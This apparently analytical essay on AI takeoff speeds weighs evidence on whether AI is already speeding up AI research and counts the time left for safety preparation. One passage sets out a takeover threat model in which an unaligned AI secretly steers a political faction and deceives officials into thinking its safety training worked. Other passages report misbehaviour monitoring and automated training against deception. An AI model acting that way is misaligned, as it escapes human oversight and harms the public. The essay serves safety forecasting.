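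Schubert was also puzzled by Ward's remark that some people expect a gradual takeoff and long timelines because they think improvements are hard. Ward answered that a sudden takeoff cannot happen in such a world, so the gradual one still comes "sooner than never". Ward then admitted to using "long timelines" in two senses, to mean long by people's usual standards and longer than they would be with the other kind of takeoff. A forecast of AGI in 2060 might be long in the first sense but not in the second, if the forecaster thinks a sudden path would take until 2080.

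### The world, people's beliefs and what to do

Much of the confusion comes from treating a claim about the world as a claim about the people who believe it, or as advice.

Ward's claim is about when AGI would arrive on a gradual path, given how much research AGI needs. It does not imply that people who expect gradual progress also expect AGI early. It may be sensible to guess that a colleague who expects a gradual takeoff also expects AGI fairly late, because the belief that improvements are hard supports both opinions.

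Yudkowsky drew an inference in the other direction, counting a long wait for AGI as some evidence for a gradual takeoff. Towards the end of the debate, he said that if AI became common enough to produce 10% economic growth, this would look like the beginning of Christiano's forecast coming true, partly because timelines would have been that long. His inference is reasonable, since each year without AGI eliminates some of the scenarios in which it arrives suddenly and soon.

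Steady progress during the wait is weaker evidence, because a few years of it would fit either a fast or a slow takeoff. In the comments on the debate, Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. He thought both of them would predict the near future by extending current trends. Christiano suspected that they disagreed about the near term and offered to bet on it.

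We can't infer from Ward's claim, or from any guess about a colleague's beliefs, what would happen if someone deliberately made progress smoother. Flights that serve a meal usually take longer than flights that don't, but serving a meal doesn't delay the landing. Similarly, gradual takeoffs could be more common in worlds where AGI comes late, even if gradual progress always makes AGI arrive earlier.

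Smoothing AI progress can hasten or delay AGI, depending on how it is done. Suppose a company releases weak but useful systems that it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. Other researchers get better tools and investors see profits, which feeds back into research and probably brings AGI sooner. Now suppose a company has already built AGI but spaces out releases of weaker versions over three years before releasing it. The public also sees smoother progress, but gets AGI three years later.

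Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal* favours slowing AI down if that gives the world a year or two to absorb technology from 2100 before it has to deal with technology from 2200. This is an argument for a longer gap between two levels of technology, whether or not gradual progress would have brought the earlier level sooner, so someone who accepts Ward's claim can agree with it.

### Why late arrival and slow takeoff often go together

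*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research group Forethought describes as a rough note, appears to contradict Ward directly. It considers worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and predicts that takeoff after full automation will be slower in the worlds where automation comes later.

An earlier takeoff would probably also be faster, for two reasons. First, AI could improve itself through better software, designing better chips or producing more chips. These feedback loops run at different speeds, and Forethought expects developers to automate the faster ones earlier. An early takeoff would therefore probably rely on software, which can improve quickly, while a late one would be more likely to depend on building factories. Second, if each improvement in intelligence is harder, more expensive or more time-consuming,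 both AGI's arrival and the takeoff take longer.

We can include this in the invented example by adding a harder world, where every step needs twice as much research and research feedback is half as strong. AGI then needs 40 units, *g* is 0.05, and every date doubles.

| World (invented illustration) | AGI, gradual path | AGI, sudden path | From first dangerous system to AGI, gradual path |
|---|---|---|---|
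| Easy | year 11.0 | year 20 | 3.1 years |
| Hard | year 22.0 | year 40 | 6.2 years |

In the hard world, AGI comes later and the gradual takeoff lasts longer, as Forethought expects. Within each world, AGI comes sooner on the gradual path, as Ward argues. The two claims are compatible because Forethought compares worlds that differ in difficulty, while Ward compares paths with the difficulty held fixed.

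The table also contains Yudkowsky's version of the comparison. Someone who expects progress to be gradual only if AI is hard, and sudden only if it is easy, should compare gradual AGI in year 22 with sudden AGI in year 20. The gradual takeoff comes later, but only because AI is harder in that world. In the same hard world, a gradual path reaches AGI 18 years earlier than a sudden one.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson found that a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier if its difficulty is held fixed. He also found that takeoff is faster if AGI is easier to develop. His middle estimate was that training AGI would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. If it took 10³¹, the probability he gives to a takeoff shorter than three years would rise from about 50% to about 70%.

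Davidson's explanation was that AI able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks was a long way off in 2023, so unless AGI was very difficult to develop, the gap between the two was small. For takeoff to last more than ten years, he generally had to assume that AGI would have needed at least 10³⁸ operations. Long timelines also make it more likely that progress has slowed by the time takeoff begins. Developers cannot keep raising the share of the world's chips they use for training indefinitely, and chip technology may be approaching its limits.

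The AI Futures Project found a similar pattern in its December 2025 model. One measure of how explosive takeoff becomes is whether AI's contribution to research speed takes less time to double each time, when the gains come from better judgement about which experiments to run and not from extra computing. Each doubling took less than about 70% as long as the previous one in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those where AI could outdo a company's best programmers by 2027.

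These percentages are not independent evidence that the real world has the same pattern. The forecasters built in part of the correlation by specifying that AI which improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at research judgement. The rest comes from settings that make automation more powerful both before and after that coding milestone. In the invented example, strong research feedback also has both effects: it brings AGI earlier than weak feedback does, and it shortens the time between the first dangerous system and AGI from about six years to about three.

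Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, is not sure the correlation is right. Part of him expects an extremely fast takeoff if AGI arrives late, because vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then. That would change how the easy and hard worlds compare, but within either world, earlier help from AI would still bring AGI sooner, for the same reason.

### Starting the comparison in mid-2028

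Some takeoff graphs fix an intermediate date rather than the research requirement or the date of AGI. Cotra's article supposes that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in physical technology, from batteries and materials to robotics and spacecraft. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year.

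On the fast view, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The new AI then creates technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work behind its own improvement, such as making chips. Progress is more gradual, and physical technology would already be visibly speeding up before mid-2028.

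Both takeoffs are set to reach the same milestone in mid-2028, so the slow one reaches every subsequent milestone later by assumption, not because of a finding about AI. Fixing the date suits Cotra's purpose of showing how much people can disagree about what comes after powerful AI even when they agree on when it arrives. But the comparison cannot show whether a slow takeoff would leave more or less time before the milestone.

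Cotra says in a footnote that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect automated science later than mid-2028, and that there would be room for more acceleration beforehand. Harder problems delay the milestone, while earlier help from AI brings it forward. Using mid-2028 for both views is like assuming that these effects cancel out. They might, but a reader interested in preparation time would want to know which is larger.

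The comparison also depends on what the vertical axis measures. Cotra notes that on the fast view, a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. Cotra plotted physical technology instead because it gives a better idea of how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. A safety researcher inside one might reasonably prefer to plot cognitive abilities.

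Even if the date of automated science is fixed, it remains uncertain how long new technologies would take to follow. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) disputes Cotra's expectation, stated elsewhere, that truly science-fictional technologies would probably appear within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly after automating its own research, but objects that few people have worked out how hard the technologies themselves would be to build.

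Epoch AI recommends choosing one technology, stating exactly what AI can do, and then estimating how long the technology would take. One could assume, for example, that each AI worker matches a human remote worker and runs on a single H100, a data-centre chip. One could also vary the number of workers, how fast they think and what machines they control. The only public example Epoch AI could find is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that, if built by abundant robot labour, could double in size in a matter of weeks.

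This method fixes the AI's abilities and lets the time vary, so it avoids some of the trouble with words like "AGI". But a takeoff forecast has to estimate when a technology will exist as well as whether it is feasible, and Epoch AI concedes that the timing is harder to establish. In 1903, for instance, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before the first rocket reached space.

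### How to read a takeoff graph

A reader can check most takeoff graphs in four steps:

1. Read the vertical axis. AI capability may climb smoothly for years while physical technology or world output barely moves.
2. Find where the lines meet. If they meet at AGI or at automated science, whoever drew the graph has assumed that date, and the graph cannot show how takeoff affects it. If they meet today, check whether both paths also have the same amount of research left.
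3. Mark the first dangerous system on each line, even if the graph labels only AGI. Measure the years from today to that system, and from that system to AGI.
4. Ask what would put the world on one line instead of the other. It could be a fact about how hard AI is, which nobody can change, or a decision that a company or government could make.

*Davidson on takeoff speeds* overlays graphs in which the slow line is higher at every point, while in the graph Yudkowsky described, the slow line finishes last. The slow line is higher throughout if AI starts helping researchers earlier and AGI is no harder to reach, but it can finish last if AGI is also harder to reach. A government that expects gradual progress would have less time than it thought in the first case and more in the second, so it needs to estimate how much research remains before it can use either graph to work out how long it has.

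## Checking whether AI is already speeding up AI research

On a gradual path, AI should start to speed up AI research well before AGI, and people should be able to detect the effect. AI companies already use their own systems heavily in research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from an expert workshop in July 2025, reports disagreement about where this leads. Some observers think it will lead to full automation and perhaps rapid acceleration, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

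In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson suggested that a company could check whether AI was speeding up its research by tracking whether its software was improving faster, testing whether AI could complete hard research tasks alone, and measuring how much more productive AI made its staff. By late 2026 researchers had done some of each, but their results conflict, in large part because they measured different parts of the research process.

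### Why faster coding may not mean faster progress

A research project might take twelve weeks: four to write code, six to run experiments and two to work out what the results mean. AI that halved the coding time would shorten the project to ten weeks, so research would go 1.2 times as fast. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the project would still take eight weeks. If AI instead chose experiments so well that the team needed only half as many, the project would take nine weeks.

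A real case is more extreme. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important calculation in Gemini, Google's main AI model, 23% faster. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

The amount of code is an even weaker guide, since AI can produce more code without saving anyone time. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would take more than twice as much coding activity. Downloads did not rise to match, so some of the extra software was probably of little use.

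Faster research may also fail to produce faster progress, because discoveries get harder. In Davidson's toy example, a single AI worker writes three research papers in three months, which doubles the efficiency of its own software, so the same chips can then run two such workers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish it in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows.

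Progress can therefore stay steady even when AI is helping a lot. If AI doubles the amount of research while each improvement becomes twice as hard to find, progress continues at its old pace, but without AI the pace would have halved. Ward's argument compares a path where AI helps with one where it doesn't, so checking it requires an estimate of how fast research would be going now without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

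### Timing developers with and without AI

METR came closest to observing whether AI is speeding up AI research, but only for programming. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

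In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

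These are probably underestimates, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

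METR now considers the second trial an unreliable guide to how much AI helps. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. METR does not put much weight on some developers' reports of very large gains, because its first trial showed how unreliable such estimates can be.

Neither trial tested researchers at an AI company, and both used tools that are now old, but they still help set a lower bound on the gain from AI. If skilled programmers turn down paid work rather than do it without AI, the true gain is unlikely to be zero, though convenience could explain some of their reluctance.

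### Google's report and its AI chief

The most direct evidence about overall progress comes from inside a leading company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also that AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI already wrote most of Google's production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate. The company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

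The 88% figure helps explain how AI can write most of the code without greatly speeding up research. If the other 12% of changes had taken 12% of programmers' time, handing them entirely to AI would make coding about 1.14 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, since the changes AI handles alone are probably the simplest ones, or larger, since steering an AI through a change may take much less time than writing the change by hand.

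Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something quite different in an interview published on November 29. He described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links it to a faster launch schedule.

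Both accounts can be true. If the problems have become harder, AI could be doing a major part of the research behind recent gains without those gains coming any faster than before. More frequent launches also fit a steady trend, because each new model can be a smaller step. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the size of the effect. A company has commercial reasons to advertise self-improvement, but it also has reasons to play down self-improvement in a safety report. I put more weight on the report because it describes a measured trend, but we can't tell from that trend what Google would have achieved without AI.

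### Choosing better experiments

Davidson thought the strongest objection to a rapid acceleration was that AI research depends on slow, expensive experiments. But he did not consider this decisive, because better researchers can get more from the same chips by catching bugs before a run starts, stopping unpromising runs early and analysing results more carefully.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how good AI is at this. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and gave them the same chip time and coding AI.

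The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

If we look only at a model's final score and ignore how much compute it used, performance doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. This is compatible with the efficiency trend because improvements get harder to find during a run. Suppose an expert spends the last 20 of the 40 hours gaining a few more points. A model that is slightly better throughout might reach the expert's final score after 20 hours. It would then count as twice as efficient, even though it might finish only a few points ahead.

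Which trend matters more depends on what AGI still requires. If it requires a long list of results that human experts could also reach, then reaching each one in half the time is a huge help. If it requires much better results than experts can find, the slower trend matters more. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the benchmark has not yet tested for major new ideas, and the finding doesn't show that people have an advantage.

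Real research is also messier than TasteVal, where every task has a fast, reliable score and the researchers don't have to choose which problem to work on. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had worked with the scores visible. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. But Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a company could spend far more on AI before it became as expensive as a person.

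#### The public record of discoveries

If AI were already choosing much better experiments throughout the field, we might expect published algorithms to improve faster. METR looked for this in August 2026 by collecting the history of seven optimisation problems, including how quickly people can train a small language model and how well the chess program Stockfish plays on fixed hardware. Progress did not clearly accelerate on any of them. AI had contributed five improvements to the language-model contest, but they made up a fairly small share of the overall progress.

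Other fields looked very different. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 security flaws by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably accelerated too, though METR found the gain hard to measure. In 2026 people using AI solved three problems from established lists of open questions, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR counts these solutions as weak evidence of acceleration.

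METR was puzzled by the lack of acceleration in algorithms. One possible explanation is that people have spent much more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it to improve algorithms. Another is that AI companies have little reason to publish tricks that make their models cheaper to train. Anthropic also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 would help with developing frontier models. The public record may therefore understate progress inside the companies, but Google's steady internal index suggests that hidden gains have not been dramatic, at least at Google.

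### Revenue as a test of gradual progress

Ward's second mechanism, the money that useful AI attracts, is easier to see from outside than AI's help with research.

In 2023, Christiano proposed a test based on revenue. He guessed that large, general AI systems would bring in about $1 billion that year and $10 billion within another two or three years. On the gradual view, he said, revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the sudden view, it would reach only some lower level first, perhaps anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion.

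That range covers six factors of ten. If each is equally likely to contain the stopping point, reaching $1 billion rules out a third of the sudden view's possibilities and multiplies the odds in favour of the gradual view by 3/2.

Revenue has since grown faster than Christiano guessed. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, and Anthropic reported $14 billion for its own that February. Together that is about $34 billion a year, three and a half orders of magnitude above the bottom of Christiano's range. By his method, the odds should now be about 2.4 times their starting value, so someone who began at 50% would be at about 70%.

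Steven Byrnes rejected the method, arguing that people can expect a sudden takeoff without forecasting the revenue of weaker software, just as the conservation of energy cannot be used to predict how quickly tritium decays. He also thought it had always been obvious that weak AI could earn a billion dollars. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and machines had been doing some of its low-quality work since the 1990s.

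Christiano replied that people who expect a sudden takeoff do make a prediction, which is that weaker systems won't transform the world first. He asked whether $10 billion or $100 billion in revenue would count as evidence, and if not, why Byrnes should be certain that the limit lay between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Byrnes could accept an AI industry as large as the internet without expecting a gradual takeoff, so revenue of $34 billion does little to refute him. But each further tenfold increase would make his view harder to defend, and Christiano's test will become much more informative if revenue reaches the trillions.

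Even then, revenue would not show how much AI investment depends on AI already being useful. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). That is almost nine times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of the year. The Bank of England said share prices depended on AI delivering the profits that investors expect. Much of this money is therefore a bet on future systems. It supports research, but only part of it is feedback from useful AI.

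### Whether takeoff has begun

There is almost no sign of takeoff in the economy as a whole. In a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter argued that takeoff could not have started in Christiano's sense, because world output had not doubled in four years and AI had no visible effect on it. Another thought takeoff had started under conditions that nobody had modelled, in which AI still fell short of AGI but was already better than most people in some areas and was making programmers and mathematicians more productive.

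The first commenter answered that weaker AI had clearly not yet transformed the world in the way Christiano expected. So if takeoff had begun, or AGI was only a couple of years away, the takeoff would probably count as fast by Christiano's own test.

I think the first commenter is right about Christiano's test, but Ward's argument only requires AI to be useful for AI research, so it can hold without any change in world output. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" abilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. Narrow abilities could improve quickly and feed back into research while most businesses notice little. The early stages would also be too small to show up clearly in GDP. The $34 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning is about 0.03% of world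 output.

AI researchers would see a takeoff like this happen gradually, but it would seem sudden to nearly everyone else. AGI would still arrive earlier because AI would be speeding up AI research, but governments would get less warning than people usually expect from a gradual takeoff.

### A range for *g* in the worked example

In the invented example, *g* is the rate at which feedback speeds up research each year. The evidence can suggest a range for *g*, but only with rough assumptions.

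A low estimate of *g* assumes that AI cuts coding time by 18%, as among METR's returning developers, and that coding takes a third of research time, as in the twelve-week project. Research would then take 6% less time. If that gain built up over three years, *g* would be about 0.02.

For a high value of *g*, suppose that experiments set the pace of all AI research and that Opus 5.5's advantage carries over to all of them. Research would then go 2.3 times as fast as before. If the field gained that speedup in two years, *g* is about 0.4.

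| Reading of the evidence (dates are an invented illustration) | *g* | First dangerous system | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no effect on research | 0 | year 12 | year 20 |
| Coding gains from METR's second trial | 0.02 | year 10.8 | year 16.8 |
| Between the low and high values | 0.1 | year 7.9 | year 11.0 |
| TasteVal's gains apply to all research | 0.4 | year 4.4 | year 5.5 |

The high value is twenty times the low one, and the AGI dates they imply are more than eleven years apart. Zero is hard to exclude, since METR's intervals include it and Google saw no significant acceleration. But a value of exactly zero would mean that AI has saved researchers no time at all, which is hard to believe when they now refuse to work without it.

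These values also leave out the effect of AI's earnings on research spending. If those earnings let spending grow 10% a year faster than it otherwise would, *g* could rise by as much as 0.1. For someone who starts near the bottom of the range, this extra spending could easily matter more than AI's own labour.

The example also keeps *g* constant, but *g* may be rising. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI research productivity increases with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the general ability of AI models. They find that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each point added at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that this figure has been increasing.

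If the 9% figure applied to all research, it would imply a *g* far above the range in the table. TasteVal's trends imply that leading models have recently gained about 18 points a year, and a 9% productivity gain per point would multiply productivity almost fivefold in a year. But the figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it probably overstates the gain for research as a whole. I would use it as evidence about the direction of *g*, not its size.

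Jaffe and Sherburn added better experiments to the same calculation. With that change, progress becomes self-sustaining over most of the range of assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI does all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

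### How forecasters read the same evidence

Some of the most recent forecasts differ by a decade or more. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model, using Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that better research judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as the skills they tested.

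The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved to an earlier forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

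Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. These estimates are compatible with both very strong feedback and a long wait.

A lot depends on whether AI research is like mathematics. Computers can check many proofs with little computation, so AI can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. But many ideas in AI research can only be judged after a large training run. METR's records support some caution, since mathematics seemed to speed up by August 2026 and public work on algorithms did not. TasteVal gives more support to Patel's view, because it shows AI getting better at choosing which runs are worth the expense.

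AI companies could settle some of this with figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. If algorithms improved faster while spending on people and experiments stayed level, that would be strong evidence for a *g* near the top of the range. If algorithms improved at the usual rate while budgets grew rapidly, AI might be contributing little, or it might be preventing a slowdown, and these figures would not show which.

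## Counting preparation time in years, research and access to capable systems

The strength of research feedback affects when AGI arrives, but governments and safety researchers also need to know how much they can get done before then. That depends on how many years are left before preparation stops helping, and on how many people do the work. Fifty people will do less safety research in five years than five thousand will. Some of the work may also need AI systems that nobody has built yet.

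### The point of no return

Kokotajlo began his 2020 argument against using GDP to measure takeoff by placing the end of the preparation window at the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day an AI attacks, but he thought it would probably come earlier. It might come when a company deploys the system or finishes training it, or years before that if weaker AI had already set events on a bad course. He expected people to lose influence gradually over a period rather than on a single day.

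Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both result from AI's abilities. Each would require its own set of abilities and follow them after some delay. The two would arrive together only if the abilities were closely related and the delays were similar, and Kokotajlo saw no good reason to assume either.

He thought the point of no return could easily come before AI sped up the whole economy. To speed up the economy, AI has to replace many workers, so it has to cost less than they do. An AI that secretly directs a political faction could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. Economic growth also requires companies to test products and build factories, which takes years, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An unaligned AI might not have to conquer anything. It could act slowly if it could persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that its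 critics were paranoid.

Christiano discussed the argument with Kokotajlo and still expected output to accelerate first. His best reply was that AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. Companies could then use each system across the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one appears, so growth would rise while AI was still fairly weak.

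They also disagreed about a historical precedent. Kokotajlo pointed out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, although world output had barely left its old trend. A commenter answered that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population had grown by 0.39% a year since 1500, and the world's by 0.18%, twice its rate over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened the precedent, but he thought an observer would have first suspected a new era of growth around 1700, when the conquests were already hard to reverse.

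Christiano's reply works best for dangers that come from AI in wide use. It works less well for a system that is dangerous because it is good at hacking, since such a system could do harm without being widely used. Kokotajlo allowed that the point of no return could also come years after growth picks up. A government that waits for the growth figures before acting is therefore assuming that growth will pick up before the point of no return, which isn't guaranteed.

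In the invented example, with *g* at 0.1, the time to prepare on the gradual path probably ends somewhere between year 7.9, when the first dangerous system arrives, and year 11.0, when AGI arrives. On the sudden path, both arrive in year 20. Most of the counts below run until AGI, which favors the gradual path.

### Calendar years

The gradual path leaves 9 to 12 fewer calendar years to prepare. Calendar years are the right unit for anything that keeps to a fixed schedule, such as an election, a doctorate or (usually) a new law, because more money does little to speed it up.

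Calendar years don't measure how many people are working on safety or what tools they have. A year with a few hundred safety staff counts the same as a year with ten thousand.

### Researcher-years

Counting researcher-years corrects for the size of the field. If a field starts with one researcher and grows by a fraction *r* each year, the total work by year *T* is

((1 + *r*)^*T* − 1)/ln(1 + *r*)

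A field that grows 20% a year does about 35 researcher-years of work per initial researcher in 11 years, and about 205 in 20 years. The 20-year sudden path has less than twice as many years but almost six times as much research, because the field is largest in the nine extra years.

| Annual growth of the safety field (invented illustration) | Researcher-years by first dangerous system, gradual path | By AGI, gradual path | By AGI, sudden path |
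|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 | 20 |
| 10% | 12 | 19 | 60 |
| 20% | 18 | 35 | 205 |
| 30% | 26 | 64 | 721 |

The faster the field would have grown anyway, the more researcher-years are lost with an early arrival. The field would have to grow about 49% a year to reach 205 researcher-years in 11 years, and about 85% a year to reach them before the first dangerous system.

The actual field has grown more slowly than that. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 600 people in technical research, growing 21% a year, and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, growing roughly 30% a year. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The rise in the total from 400 to 1,100 would be 40% a year, but some of it probably comes from a more complete list of organisations.

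The count covers people at organisations that work on AI safety, so it misses researchers elsewhere who do similar work. A researcher at one Berkeley centre said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. An undercount affects the growth rate less than the total, unless the missing part is growing faster. Another reader compared the field with research on making AI more capable, which seemed to be growing 30% to 40% a year. If that is right, safety research was growing but becoming a smaller share of AI research.

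#### Why recruits don't immediately become researchers

The number of people who want to join the AI safety field is not the main limit. By one count from April 2026, fellowships expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, about twice the field's 2025 staff. Many of those programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

The field lacks people to supervise junior researchers. MATS Research, which runs one of the largest fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision. AI may be making this worse. Juniors often accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice, and the interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

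Growth of 49% a year therefore requires the number of supervisors to grow quickly too, and supervisors take years to train. Forethought expects that if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, a shortage of talent will limit safety work more than a shortage of funds, because few projects could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in so little time.

A researcher-year is also a crude unit. A year of work by a new graduate counts the same as a year of work by the founder of a research programme, and ten people working for one year count the same as one person working for ten.

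### Industry's work on alignment

The table uses the same growth rate on both paths, which may understate growth on the gradual one. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that the kind of takeoff affects who works on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. In a sudden takeoff, the risk never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so people who already worry about catastrophe do most of the research. In a gradual takeoff, many of the same problems appear first in weaker systems, and companies work on them because they want their products to behave well.

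Shlegeris had come to think that companies would use simple versions of several alignment methods without prompting. For example, when developers train a system to answer questions, they will use their existing systems to help check its answers. He was less sure that they would push these methods as far as they could go. Safety researchers should therefore identify the problems companies will neglect and work on those.

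Much of this has happened. In September 2026 OpenAI described alignment work on its GPT-6 Astra model, from choosing training data to grading the model's behaviour during later training. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. The company was also broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The interviews by MATS Research describe a class of jobs at AI companies that involve turning safety research into working products. Companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff, so a list of safety organisations would probably miss many of them.

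Huo (2026) reports in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that researchers who spoke to the US broadcaster NPR thought the leading companies were racing to make AI more capable and autonomous while safety fell behind. A company can halve the number of flags and still fall behind on safety if its next model is much more capable. The problems Shlegeris expected companies to neglect, such as those that appear only in stronger systems, also do the least harm to today's products.

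The boost to growth also has to come early. Suppose the safety field on the gradual path grows 20% a year until weaker systems begin to cause alarm in year 5. It would then have to grow about 94% a year for the remaining six years to reach 205 researcher-years by AGI. Companies might manage that for a while by moving engineers from other projects, but the quality of the work would probably suffer because experienced supervisors are scarce.

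### AI's help with safety research

If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up AI research generally, the gradual path recovers some of the lost work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that there are too few human researchers to pursue all the promising ideas in alignment. They gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. A score of 1 would mean the strong model did as well as one trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at about $22 an hour, and beat a human-tuned baseline.

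In a later, broader experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train away ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip and tried to improve the model's scores on safety tests. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests.

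The best automated methods beat the human ones. According to Anthropic, they closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the human methods. They also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents ideas from the human researchers at the start did not help.

Eight hours is very little time for alignment research, so the experiment shows that AI is fast, but not that it can do what a good team does in a year. Chen and colleagues also chose failures with public tests that score each attempt. Some of the most important safety problems, such as how to supervise an AI whose work people cannot judge, have no test like this. On those problems, people checking an automated researcher's work could miss its mistakes.

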